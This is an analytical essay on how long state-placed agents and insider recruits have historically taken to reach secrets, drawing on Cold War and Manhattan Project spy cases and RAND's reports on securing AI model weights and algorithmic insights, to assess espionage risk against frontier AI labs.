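# How long placed agents take to reach secrets, and whether that suits espionage against frontier AI labs

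## Placed agents, recruits and what they could take from an AI lab

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable AI models. They hold secrets that a foreign state could use, and one of the oldest ways to get a company's secrets is through its staff. A state can get its own agent hired or recruit an existing employee.

Suppose a state picks a promising student this year and steers her towards a lab. She has to finish her degree, probably add a doctorate, get through the interviews, and then join a team that handles something worth stealing. If that takes six years and the lab releases a stronger model every six months, it will have released twelve more models by the time she gets there. She would steal whatever the lab has by then, so the delay alone does not make the effort pointless. But her handlers have to choose a lab before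 anyone has thought of the secrets she would steal, and that lab may fall behind in the meantime.

Whether a state would make that bet depends on how long agents take to reach secrets, how fast the secrets lose their value, and what the state could get sooner by other means. Comparing these requires some care with terms, because writers on espionage and writers on AI security divide the subject into different categories.

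### Who was working for the state, and when

The routes into a lab differ most clearly on one question: was the person working for the state before joining the target?

If so, the person is a *placed agent*. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024) of how thieves might steal frontier models, calls this route "candidate placement" and describes an adversary that employs and trains people before they join an organisation and helps them become strong candidates for sensitive posts. The training need not aim at any particular company. Many employers filter applicants by similar criteria, so a state that places people at scale can use agents it trained long before it chose a target. A *directed career* is a form of placement that starts early, often while the person is still a student. The state steers them towards a sensitive job over the years that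 follow.

Intelligence services have older terms for a person who joined first and began working for the state afterwards. *Terms & Definitions of Interest for Counterintelligence Professionals* (Reagan, 2014) collects them for staff of the US Department of Defense. In its definitions, *recruitment in place* means enlisting someone who keeps their existing post while secretly reporting to a foreign service. Most of those definitions concern officials and diplomats, but the term fits a company researcher well enough, provided the researcher has the access the state wants or can soon get it. A *volunteer* is also an insider, but one who contacts the foreign state unasked. RAND puts both in a single category, "bribes and cooperation", which includes employees whom an adversary pays and employees who already have a grievance or a cause.

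A person can work for a state without knowing it. Several of the definitions Reagan collected allow for a recruit who doesn't know that a government is behind the request, and RAND points out that a recruiter can pose as anybody and fit the story to the employee's convictions. The question above depends on whether the state was directing the person, whatever the person believed.

An invented example shows why it matters whether an agent is recruited before or after gaining access. A physics student moves abroad at 22 because the university is good. She finishes a doctorate at 28, joins a frontier lab at 29, and by 32 works on the team that trains its largest models. That year an intelligence officer from her home country approaches her for the first time, and she agrees to help. She is a recruit in place. A classmate has the same degrees, joined the lab when she did and works on the same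 team. But he agreed to work for the intelligence service at 22, before he left home, and chose his subject and employer on its advice. He has followed a directed career. Their CVs look the same, but the service waited ten years for his access, whereas she already had access when it recruited her. Counting her as a placed agent because she was foreign and had studied abroad would add to the record a ten-year placement that never happened.

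The same rule applies to shorter intervals. If the officer had won her over at 29, in the weeks between the job offer and her first day, she would count as a placed agent, though a very late one.

Two further routes are remote hires and contractors. A *remote hire* is someone employed to work from a distance, often under a false identity in the cases that matter here. Such a person has usually worked for the state from the start and so counts as a placed agent, but a job that never requires entering the building poses different problems for both sides. A *contractor* is a person or firm outside the payroll to whom the target gives access to its systems, data or premises. A contractor may have worked for the state from the start or come over to it later. RAND lists vendors with access to information under supply chain attacks, separately from human sources, which makes them easy to overlook.

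### Weights and insights

An agent who gets inside could go after two rather different things.

*Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. RAND concentrated on them because they condense all the computing power, data and methods that went into the training. Its report cited a training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a language model processes. Newer models have long since overtaken both, but theft is appealing because a thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs hardware to run it on and knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure it had before training began, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

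The weights are one large digital object. RAND estimated the biggest models of 2024 at terabytes and expected them to grow. This size gives the defender a better chance of noticing or blocking a copy on its way out. Most people who use the weights at work don't need to read them in full, so a lab can have them work through an interface that resists copying. RAND recommends that a lab keep its weights only on servers, never on laptops, even at the second-lowest of its five security levels.

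*Research insights* are the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's earlier work to this second kind of secret, which it calls algorithmic insights. They include improvements to training, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data; methods used after the main training run; and tricks that make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable in use. The definition excludes weights and raw datasets.

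Insights are spread across source code, design documents, chat logs, slides and the memories of the people who worked on them. They range from a tuning trick that someone could explain in a few sentences of conversation to a training pipeline that takes tens of thousands of lines of code to build. A small insight can still be important, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, which experts at their workshop thought could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

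A thief can use stolen weights on the first day, because they are a working model. A stolen insight gives the thief nothing to run, but it may improve every model the thief trains from then on. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A state that had obtained the core of that method before its publication could have made each of its own models considerably more useful, provided it had the chips, data and engineers to train them. A thief without those resources could still pass the insight on to somebody better equipped.

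An employee can carry an insight out of the building in memory, and according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a single knowledgeable employee can be enough for such a theft. Nobody can memorise terabytes of model weights, so an agent sent to steal them is more likely to play a part in a larger operation, for instance by helping hackers gain initial access to the network, which is one of the uses RAND describes for human sources. Whoever holds the weights can also learn something about the methods that produced them.

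### RAND's five levels of attacker

The 2024 report also introduced a scale that ranks attackers by what they can put into one operation. RAND developed it in consultation with experts from government, the security industry and the AI companies, and the 2026 report uses it unchanged. The levels are labelled OC, for operational capacity, and each includes the capacities of those below it.

| Level | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical attackers |
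|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer means but real access | Several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many foreign intelligence agencies, in their standard operations |
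| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, in their few top-priority operations |

These definitions explicitly include human intelligence, which means gathering secrets through people, at OC4 and OC5. Insiders appear at OC3, because a researcher acting alone has little money or training but a lot of access. A placed agent has an insider's access and the backing of a state.

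RAND allots a year to an OC4 operation and estimates that the leading states can mount more than a hundred of these annually. Six years of grooming a student would not fit in that time, but the year is a rough measure of effort, and a state that already has trained agents has done most of the waiting. For OC5 operations, RAND allows for years of work, on top of access that the state has built up over decades.

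RAND also asked its experts how likely each kind of attack was to succeed. Candidate placement got the lowest score, a chance of at most 20 percent, for every attacker up to OC3. Its score rose to between 40 and 60 percent at OC4 and to more than 80 percent at OC5. Bribes and cooperation scored 60 to 80 percent at both OC3 and OC4, and the same as placement at OC5. On these figures, an ordinary state operation is more likely to succeed through people already inside than by placing a candidate, and only a top-priority operation has equal odds with both.

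The scores are weaker evidence than they look. They apply to an average technology company with basic security, and success means a step that directly helps towards stealing the weights, which may be well short of theft. They are a rough centre of expert opinion, and the experts' answers varied widely. They also reflect the attacker's willingness to go ahead, given the cost and risk. They don't include an estimate of how long a placement takes, so a state in a hurry could learn little from them.

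### Four measures of time

*Time-to-access* is the time from when a state first tasks or approaches a person to when that person first gains access to the secrets the state wants. If an intelligence service approaches a student in September 2026 and she first opens the lab's training code in September 2032, her time-to-access is six years.

Both ends of that interval need to be defined carefully. Intelligence officers usually describe recruitment as a cycle. In the version by James Olson, a former chief of counterintelligence at the CIA, which Reagan reproduces, an officer spots a candidate, assesses them, develops the relationship and then makes the pitch. Spotting and assessing can happen without any contact, so they don't count towards the interval. At the other end, starting work at a lab doesn't necessarily give someone access. Under one of Reagan's definitions, people in the room where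 classified information is kept have no access to it if security measures prevent them from learning it. Labs can create the same situation through *compartmentation*, dividing secrets so that each employee sees only what their work requires. For a recruit who already has access, time-to-access is zero, and the state waits only as long as it takes to win the person over.

*Shelf life* is how long a stolen item gives its holder an advantage over what they could build or obtain lawfully. If a state steals a model's weights in January and another company releases an equally good open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) in September, the shelf life was eight months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a stolen insight can lose its advantage when a better technique replaces it or when somebody else discovers the same thing independently.

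*Tenure* is the time an agent keeps useful access before leaving, moving to other work or getting caught. If an agent gains access to the training code and the lab moves her to customer support eighteen months later, her tenure is eighteen months, although she may still remember what she learned.

A state's *horizon* is how long, from now, further secrets from the target would still matter to it. If a government expects at the end of 2026 that its own companies will match the lab by the end of 2029, and it would have no use for the lab's secrets after that, its horizon is three years.

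## How long placed agents have taken to reach secrets

Karel Koecher, a Czechoslovak agent, took about ten years to get from his recruitment to a job at the CIA. Dates survive for nearly every stage, so his case is useful for seeing how long each one takes.

Koecher's service opened an agent's file on him around January 1963. In September 1965 it sent him and his wife Hana abroad with orders to infiltrate American intelligence. *The “Rino” Case* (Žáček, 2022) takes these dates from the file, which survives in a Prague archive. According to Natasha Frost, writing for History.com, Koecher asked how he was supposed to penetrate the CIA, and his superior told him that was up to him.

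The couple posed as defectors. They arrived in the United States on 4 December 1965, according to a chronology by the former CIA officer Christopher Burgess on ClearanceJobs. Koecher earned a doctorate at Columbia University, taught at a college on Staten Island and worked for Radio Free Europe. He became an American citizen in 1971 and applied to the CIA in April 1972. He took a lie-detector test that October, and on 5 February 1973 he started work as a translator in a unit that processed secret recordings of Soviet-bloc officials.

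| Step | Koecher's dates | Length | Who mostly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection and training | January 1963 to September 1965 | 2 years 8 months | The state |
| Entry to the country | September to December 1965 | 3 months | The target's government |
| Building a background, including citizenship | December 1965 to April 1972 | 6 years 4 months | Both |
| Hiring and vetting | April 1972 to February 1973 | 10 months | The target |
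| Promotion to a useful post | Not needed | None | The target |

Hiring and vetting together took only ten months of the ten years Koecher needed to reach secrets. He spent most of that time living as an immigrant, and he had to become a citizen before he could apply. He also earned a doctorate, but he probably didn't need one to translate tapes, since he was a native speaker of Czech.

He gave his own side a slightly different account, telling his case officer that he had begun in February 1973 by reading Czechoslovak newspapers for the Pentagon and had moved to the CIA unit only that September. The two versions differ by only seven months, and because the unit worked under Army cover, they may partly describe the same job.

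### Which steps a state can shorten

A state has the most control over selection and training. Koecher trained for two years, according to Time's *Picking Up the Czech*, but a service in a hurry could teach the essentials faster, or while the agent was studying. It could also use someone it had already trained for another purpose, as RAND pointed out.

An intelligence service saves the most time by choosing someone who can skip the slow steps, such as a citizen who doesn't need to immigrate or a graduate who doesn't need to study. But there are fewer such people than willing 18-year-olds, and they have careers to lose.

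Building a background is harder to speed up. A state can pay an agent's university fees and suggest a subject, but the agent still has to spend the time that the university requires for a degree and the law requires for residence and citizenship.

An intelligence service may have little control over when a suitable job opens for its agent, as the career of Günter Guillaume shows. Guillaume was the East German agent who became an aide to the West German chancellor, Willy Brandt. After his arrest, an official commission examined his hiring, and the Bundestag published its findings as *Bericht, den die Kommission „Vorbeugender Geheimschutz" über die Prüfung von Sicherheitsfragen*. A change of government in 1969 had left the Chancellery, the chancellor's office, with posts to fill. Guillaume, by then a party organiser in Frankfurt, first tried a minister he knew, who had nothing suitable. He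 then approached a head of department at the Chancellery, who knew him from earlier political work and proposed him for a job dealing with trade unions. East Germany could not have planned the timing of these events when it sent him west thirteen years earlier.

The target also decides how long vetting lasts. The Chancellery asked for a security check on 4 December 1969, and the domestic intelligence agency cleared Guillaume less than eight weeks later, on 26 January 1970, with several of its inquiries still unanswered. In 1955 an informant had warned that East Germany seemed to have freed Guillaume for work in the West, and the Berlin police had filed the warning. Officials knew part of this in 1970 and questioned him about it, but they never assembled the full record. A longer check was possible and might have stopped him.

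Getting into a useful post can be the slowest step. Theresa Squillacote, an American who worked for East Germany, went to law school because its foreign intelligence service, the HVA, suggested it. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Squillacote* (2000), she then followed her father into the agency that oversees American labour relations, and realised only later that this was the wrong direction. She used her father's connections to get a temporary posting to a congressional committee on the armed services, and got a permanent job at the Pentagon only in 1991. During her years in government she also applied to the CIA, the National Security Agency, the armed services and several departments, but the HVA had no way to make any of them hire her.

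A service can also lose time through its own mistakes. Czechoslovak intelligence broke off contact with Koecher in September 1971 because he refused to come home. He then took the decisive step, applying to the CIA, with nobody directing him. Czechoslovak intelligence learned from his letters to relatives that he had found a job in Washington, and it met him again in July 1973. A deputy minister then vetoed the next meeting the day before it was due. As Žáček recounts, the service received its first CIA material in August 1974, eighteen months after Koecher had gained access.

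### Eight cases

Time-to-access in the table below runs from first approach or tasking to first access. The intervals for Guillaume, Myers and Squillacote are approximate because some of their dates are known only to the year.

| Agent and target | First approach or tasking | Joined the target | First useful access | Exposed | Time-to-access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karel Koecher, CIA | About January 1963 | February 1973 | February 1973 | November 1984 | 10 years |
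| Günter Guillaume, West German Chancellery | 1954 | January 1970 | January 1970 | April 1974 | 15 to 16 years |
| Ana Montes, Defense Intelligence Agency | Summer 1984 | September 1985 | September 1985 | September 2001 | Just over 1 year |
| Kendall Myers, State Department | Mid-1979 | 1977, before recruitment | 1985 | June 2009 | About 6 years |
| Theresa Squillacote, US Defense Department | 1979 to 1981 | 1991 | 1991 | October 1997 | 10 to 12 years |
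| Glenn Duffy Shriver, CIA | 2004 | Never | Never | June 2010 | None |
| Ji Chaoqun, US Army Reserve | About 2013 | 2016 | Never | September 2018 | None |
| Russian illegals, US policy circles | 1990s onwards | No single target | None charged | June 2010 | None |

The Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, recruited Guillaume in 1954, according to *Szpieg u kanclerza*, an article on the Polish history site Przystanek Historia. He crossed to the West with his wife in May 1956, joined the Social Democrats the next year and held paid party posts from 1964. Even in the Chancellery, he may have had little access to secrets. The historian Münkel (2013) writes in *Kampagnen, Spione, geheime Kanäle* that neither of his two jobs there normally brought him sensitive documents, except when he travelled with Brandt.

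*Montes.* A fellow student who was working for Cuba approached her in the summer of 1984, and she agreed to help that December. She applied to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, in June 1985 and started there in September. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) leaves open whether Cuba chose the DIA for her. She always denied that it had, but during plea bargaining her lawyer said the Cubans had picked the agency and helped with her application.

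Myers is a borderline placement because he already had a foothold at the State Department when Cuba recruited him, though not yet the access that made him valuable. He had been lecturing at the department's training institute since 1977, two years before his recruitment, the Taipei Times (2009) reported. A Cuban intelligence officer who had spoken at the institute invited him to Cuba in December 1978, according to the Justice Department's *Former State Department Official Sentenced to Life in Prison*. About six months after the trip, the officer visited Myers and his future wife in South Dakota and they agreed to serve Cuba, according to the official account in PJ Media's *Agent 202 to Agent 123* (2009). Prosecutors alleged that the couple returned to Washington in 1980 to spy, according to History News Network's *Couple's Capital Ties Said to Veil Spying for Cuba*. Myers received a Top Secret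 clearance in 1985 and began working for the department's intelligence bureau in 1988.

Squillacote's husband, already an HVA agent, recruited her sometime between 1979 and 1981. She seems to have reached the kind of information her handlers wanted only when she joined the Defense Department in 1991, and by then East Germany no longer existed. Prosecutors produced no evidence that she ever gave East Germany a classified document. The four she handed over went to an FBI agent posing as a South African intelligence officer.

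Chinese intelligence officers befriended Shriver, an American, in Shanghai in 2004 and paid him about $70,000 over the following years to seek a US government job. He failed the State Department's entrance examination, then applied to the CIA in 2007. The FBI arrested him in 2010, before the CIA had hired him.

Ji came to Chicago as a student in 2013 and worked for officers of China's Ministry of State Security while he studied for a master's degree in engineering. In 2016 he enlisted in the Army Reserve through a programme for foreigners with skills the armed forces needed. The FBI arrested him in 2018, and none of the charges involved classified material.

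*The Russian illegals.* Illegals are intelligence officers who live abroad without diplomatic cover, usually under false identities. The FBI arrested ten people working for Russia in June 2010, some of whom had lived in the United States since the 1990s. Prosecutors charged them with acting as unregistered foreign agents, but never with espionage. They fit the table only loosely because their main task was to cultivate people close to policymaking, so most weren't trying to get a particular secret job.

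### A median of ten years, from five cases

Five of the eight reached secrets, after waits that ranged from just over one year to about sixteen. The median is about ten years.

The median of five numbers can shift a lot when one of them changes. It falls to about seven and a half years if Koecher and Guillaume are counted from when their services sent them west, and Montes from when she agreed to spy. Koecher's later start has some justification, because his service first used him at home. Leaving out Myers, who was already inside when he was recruited, gives a median of between ten and eleven years for the other four. Keeping him but dating his useful access to 1988 instead of 1985 doesn't change the median. "Seven to eleven years" is therefore a fairer summary than ten, though it is still based on only five people.

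These figures leave out the three attempts that never reached secrets, counting the illegals as one attempt. If those three are treated as endless waits, the median for all eight attempts rises to about thirteen years. That overstates the delay, since the FBI cut the three short and some might otherwise have succeeded. But a service deciding whether to send someone has to consider failed attempts too.

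Spies in general often fail. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, studied 67 Americans who began espionage-related offences after 1989 and found that investigators had intercepted a quarter of them before they passed anything on. Most of them were not placed agents. Placed agents may well fail more often, because they must first get hired.

### Why Montes took one year and Guillaume about sixteen

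These times differ mainly because some agents started much further from their targets than others. Koecher and Guillaume started behind the Iron Curtain, and each had to build a new life in the West before anyone in government would consider him. Squillacote was an American, but she still had to qualify as a lawyer and get into the right department. Myers already had a connection with the State Department.

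When the Cubans approached Montes, she already had almost everything she needed to reach secrets. She was 27, an American citizen, and a paralegal at the Justice Department, where she had worked since 1979. She had finished the coursework for a master's degree in Latin American studies. Based on a 1980 FBI investigation, the Justice Department had judged her eligible for Top Secret material and for *sensitive compartmented information* (SCI), which is intelligence with further restrictions on access.

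The DIA was also in a hurry, because it had grown under the Reagan administration and had too few analysts to support American policy in Central America. It gave Montes an interim clearance on arrival, then asked its own security staff to approve her SCI access before her new background check was complete. They did so in February 1986, relying partly on the five-year-old investigation. An agency that badly needs people will shorten the steps it controls, including for a spy.

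Montes counts as a placed agent because she was working for Cuba when she joined the DIA, but she has a lot in common with a recruit in place. She had already spent years in study and government service when Cuba first contacted her, so Cuba did not have to plan those years or wait for them to pass. Her case is evidence that a state can place somebody in about a year if it can find a sympathiser who needs only one new job to reach the secrets. We can learn little from it about how fast a state could get a student or a foreigner into the same job.

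Even her wait looks longer if only secrets about Cuba count. At first she was helping Cuba's allies in Nicaragua, and the DIA assigned her to work on El Salvador. She moved to the Cuba desk in February 1993, more than eight years after her recruitment. Guillaume's wait, by contrast, looks shorter if East Germany sent him to report on the Social Democrats. He could do that from inside the party for years before he entered the Chancellery, so his time-to-access would be nearer ten years than sixteen. A service that will take whatever its agent can reach has a shorter wait than one that needs a particular secret.

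### What the record leaves out

The table includes only agents who were caught. After the Montes case, a defence counterintelligence official told the inspector general's team, "We only really catch the dumb spies," and put her capture down to luck. Larger collections have the same limit. *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh 2021) covers 1,485 people who spied on American soil between 1990 and 2019, all of them identified. A longer list of identified spies would give a steadier median, but it would not show how spies who were never caught differ from those who were.

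The record could be biased in either direction. It may be missing quick placements, because an agent who gets in, takes one thing and leaves for an ordinary career gives investigators little to find. It is surely missing failures too. If a foreign service steered someone towards an intelligence agency, but that person failed the examination and became a teacher, investigators probably never noticed.

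Archives can help where a state has collapsed, because they include people nobody caught at the time. Researchers can check Koecher's account against his file, and HVA records helped to convict Squillacote. But Münkel notes that the great majority of the HVA's files have not survived, and the services that matter most to an AI lab have not opened their archives.

Cases also become known years late. The five agents who gained access went about four, six, twelve, sixteen and twenty-four years before they were exposed. If that pattern holds, most people whom a state placed in a sensitive job during the past decade are still undiscovered. The lack of known long placements at AI companies is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

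Another difficulty is that all five successful placements here targeted governments, even though commercial spying is well documented. Nowrasteh found that companies were the victims in 16.3 percent of his cases. The dates only partly support the idea that government vetting explains the long waits and that a company would be much quicker to enter. Koecher waited ten months from application or job offer to first day, Montes about three months, and Guillaume eleven weeks. Removing these waits would take less than a year off the median.

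The requirement that employees be citizens caused a much longer delay. If the CIA had been willing to hire new immigrants, Koecher could in principle have started work there within three years of being recruited as a spy. An employer without such a rule might admit a foreign agent years earlier than these cases suggest. Other delays would remain. Guillaume spent most of his wait rising through a political party, and Squillacote spent much of hers in the wrong career. Neither delay came from a security check, and a company that wants rare skills can also make an agent spend a long time acquiring them. War can also change how long an agent takes, as it did for George Koval and the other atomic spies of the 1940s.

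### How long the access lasted

Some states have waited this long because a well-placed agent may stay for decades. *Cuba Friends in High Places* (Stewart and Burton, 2009), which summarises the court papers, reports that Myers had a Top Secret clearance from 1985 until he retired in October 2007, and that Cuba was still running him that year. He therefore had about twenty-two years of access after a wait of six. The Justice Department said that for his last six years he had daily access to classified databases as a senior analyst. In his final fourteen months he looked at more than 200 sensitive or classified reports on Cuba, although his job was to analyse Europe, the Taipei Times reported.

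Montes waited little more than a year to reach secrets, then spied for sixteen years. Her access improved over that time as she became one of the US government's leading analysts on Cuba. Both of Cuba's agents spied for far longer than they took to reach secrets, and both were Americans with jobs or contacts in Washington before Cuba approached them.

The agents whom communist Europe sent or steered over longer distances did worse. Guillaume worked in the Chancellery for four years and was under suspicion for the last of them. He got his best material on a trip to Norway with Brandt in 1973, when he saw top-secret papers, but according to Münkel the courier feared discovery and the films never reached East Berlin. His arrest then helped bring down Brandt, whom East Germany by then wanted to keep in office. Squillacote worked at the Pentagon for about six years, but for nearly all of that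 time she had no state to spy for.

Koecher had a two-year contract with the translation unit. He told his handlers about the tapping of Soviet offices in Bogotá and Beirut and described several dozen colleagues, some of whom the KGB apparently then tried to recruit. The KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, valued the information at $20,000. But the contract ran out, and Koecher failed to find another post inside the CIA. At a meeting in Czechoslovakia in September 1976, the head of intelligence told him that he could carry on in America only if he got a long-term contract or a permanent job at the agency, because otherwise his staying there had no intelligence value. The service dropped him two days later, thirteen years after it had opened his file. It decided in 1981 to take him back, but he never regained his access.

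## Placed agents and volunteers in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, ran from 1942 to 1946, which was too short for an intelligence service to start and finish a ten-year placement like Koecher's. Yet at least seven people who worked on the bomb passed secrets to the Soviet Union. One of them, George Koval, was a trained agent whom Moscow had sent to the United States before the programme existed.

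In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview*, Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says that a British report judging an atomic bomb feasible reached Moscow in October 1941 through a spy in London. A few months later the KGB (the Soviet civilian intelligence service, which then had other names) told its New York office to make the bomb a priority and to approach several leading American scientists, but it recruited none of them. The historian John Earl Haynes, in the Nuclear Museum's *John Earl Haynes’s Interview*, calls 1941 to 1943 barren years for the KGB's efforts in America.

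That changed in 1944. The table gives the dates for the four best-documented spies. The Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico designed the bomb, and Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, enriched uranium for it.

| Spy | First tasking or contact | Joined the programme | Reached bomb secrets | Time-to-access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Koval | 1939 | August 1944 | August 1944, at Oak Ridge | About 5 years |
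| Klaus Fuchs | About 1941 | Summer 1941, in Britain | Summer 1941; Los Alamos in 1944 | Zero in Britain; about 3 years to Los Alamos |
| Theodore Hall | October 1944 | Earlier in 1944 | Earlier in 1944, at Los Alamos | Zero |
| David Greenglass | Late 1944 | August 1944 | August 1944, at Los Alamos | Zero |

### Koval's route to Oak Ridge

Koval grew up in Iowa, and his parents moved the family to the Soviet Union in 1932. He graduated from a chemical institute in Moscow in 1939, and the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, immediately recruited and trained him. The CIA's *Review Sleeper Agent* (2021), a review of Ann Hagedorn's biography of Koval, dates his arrival in San Francisco to September 1940, though Koval later gave October. He lived under his real name and hid his Soviet years. The GRU had ordered him to collect research on chemical and biological weapons.

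In the autumn of 1941 he enrolled in chemistry classes at Columbia University in New York, a centre of early atomic research. Hagedorn writes that he was supposed to get to know the head of his department, who worked closely with the physicists. This is the closest the GRU is known to have come to directing him towards work on the bomb, and he soon left the university.

The Army eventually brought Koval into the Manhattan Project, though his handlers had tried to keep him from being drafted. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*, the electrical firm that gave him cover got his military service deferred for a year from February 1942. The Russian historian Vladimir Lota writes that the GRU feared conscription would end his work on chemical weapons. The Army drafted him in February 1943, when the deferment ran out. It sent him to study electrical engineering in New York and then,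 in August 1944, posted him to Oak Ridge to monitor radiation. The job gave him a top-secret clearance and access to the whole site. In June 1945 the Army moved him to Dayton, Ohio, where a plant made polonium for the initiator, the small device that starts the bomb's chain reaction.

Koval therefore took about five years to reach secrets from the start of his GRU training, or a little under three from his time at Columbia. Either is much shorter than the median of about ten years for the later placed agents. He could skip their slowest steps because he was a native English speaker who had grown up in the United States.

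The dates and postings are well established, but what Koval passed on is much less certain. Hagedorn, relying on GRU documents and Russian histories, credits him with passing on the layouts of both plants and methods for producing plutonium and polonium. According to the Nuclear Museum's profile of Koval, the GRU received a report from him on 13 February 1946 briefly describing how the Americans made polonium.

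When Vladimir Putin made Koval a Hero of the Russian Federation in 2007, the Defence Ministry's newspaper announced that Soviet scientists had prepared the initiator of their first bomb to a "recipe" he had supplied. A brief description of polonium production is much less than a recipe for an initiator. He may have sent much more, but Haynes told the Nuclear Museum that historians know almost nothing about GRU operations in this period and are unsure how far to trust the little that has come out. Holloway argues more modestly in the Smithsonian Magazine article that Koval knew polonium from Oak Ridge played some part in the bomb, and that this helped the Soviets connect the work there with the work at Los Alamos.

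### Three spies who came by their own careers

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain. In the summer of 1941 Rudolf Peierls, one of the two physicists who had started the British bomb project, hired him for theoretical work. According to the confession that London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs* quotes, Fuchs decided to spy when he learned what the work was for. He contacted Soviet intelligence through the Communist Party, so he was a volunteer who already had access.

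Britain sent Klaus Fuchs to the United States in late 1943, after the two countries had partly merged their programmes. He worked in New York on separating uranium and moved to Los Alamos in 1944. On a strict reading he was a placed agent there, because he was already working for Moscow when he arrived. But the British and American governments had chosen him, and the KGB had so little to do with the move that it lost track of him for months. It found him again when he visited his sister.

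Fuchs gave the Soviets the most valuable material. At Los Alamos he worked on implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by crushing its core with explosives. *Spies*, a history page from the laboratory, records that he gave sketches of Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, to his courier. He also passed on early work on the hydrogen bomb. Haynes told the Nuclear Museum that Fuchs was a very highly placed and useful source.

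Theodore Hall graduated from Harvard at 18, and his professors recommended him to the project. He learned the project's purpose only when he reached Los Alamos. On leave in October 1944, he went looking for Soviet intelligence and had some trouble finding anyone who could take up his offer. He later gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

David Greenglass was a machinist whom the Army drafted and sent to Los Alamos. His wife, Ruth, told his sister, Ethel Rosenberg, and Ethel's husband, Julius, about a big secret project in New Mexico. Julius, who ran a spy network for the KGB, recognised the project from his briefings. Army counterintelligence knew Julius was a communist, so he recruited Ruth and sent her to ask David to spy, and David agreed. According to the Nuclear Museum, Greenglass provided a crude sketch of the implosion bomb and twelve pages of notes in the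 middle of 1945. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) adds that he supplied a physical sample of part of the trigger. The physicist Philip Morrison later dismissed the sketch that Greenglass provided for the Rosenbergs' trial as childlike and of little use to the Soviets, but a judge found that it gave away the principle of implosion.

Hall and Greenglass were probably more useful to Moscow because Fuchs was there too. Lavrenty Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence and later the bomb project, suspected that his British spies were feeding him disinformation. With three sources at Los Alamos, who didn't all see the same things, the Soviets could check one report against another.

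### How much the secrets helped

Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviets are fairly close. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov put it at one or two years at most, in an interview that appears in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone. It also notes that in 1946 the CIA expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. The Soviets tested theirs in August 1949, a few months before that range began. Neither estimate of time saved separates out Koval's contribution.

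Haynes puts more weight on cost. The Americans had tried several ways to separate uranium and to make plutonium, and the Soviets learned which ones worked, so they could skip the failures. He believes this let them build the bomb with a fraction of the time and money, which mattered a great deal to a country the war had ruined.

Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, doubts that anyone can measure how much time espionage saved the Soviets, because they repeated all the work independently. He also notes that most of the effort in building a bomb goes into making the uranium or plutonium, and the Soviets had to work out most of that for themselves. In August 1945 they did not even know where they would get enough uranium. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that Soviet scientists found a hundred tons of uranium oxide in Germany, and that Igor Kurchatov, the head of the bomb project, thought it had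 saved a year on their first reactor. By that estimate, the uranium oxide saved about as much time as Fuchs did.

The Soviet Union also took a long time to use the intelligence it had. Nobody acted on the British report of October 1941 while the German army was advancing on Moscow, and Stalin ordered a small research project only in September 1942. Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues about the spies. Holloway's history of the project, summarised by the Carnegie Corporation (1995), describes how he suggested promising ideas in seminars and left the physicists to investigate them. The work stayed at laboratory scale until Hiroshima. For almost four years, a faster spy would have gained the Soviets little, because their leaders were not in a hurry.

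### Luck, and having someone in the country

Nobody has shown that Moscow arranged Koval's posting. The nuclear historian Robert Norris called it "just a lucky hit for the GRU", and Hagedorn thinks the Army put a capable soldier where he was useful. But such luck was less rare than it sounds, because the Army had a limited supply of conscripts with technical training and put many of them into a special detachment for the project. A trained chemist of military age had a much better chance of landing there than an ordinary recruit. Greenglass also came through that detachment, as did Oscar Seborer, an electrical engineer whom Klehr and Haynes identified as a fourth Soviet spy at Los Alamos.

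The reviewer for the CIA calls Koval's case a textbook example of patience in intelligence work, since the GRU had built a network that was ready for opportunities years away. That is fair, but nobody knows how many of the other agents the GRU sent abroad in those years never came near anything important, so his success is weak evidence of how likely a placed agent is to reach secrets.

The case for starting early is stronger when the alternative is starting late. If the GRU had chosen a new chemist in early 1942, when Moscow made the bomb a priority, and he had needed the same five years as Koval, he would have reached Oak Ridge in early 1947, about a year and a half after Hiroshima. A more direct route might have been quicker, since Koval spent part of his time on other work. But the quickest route turned out to be conscription, which Koval's handlers were trying to avoid.

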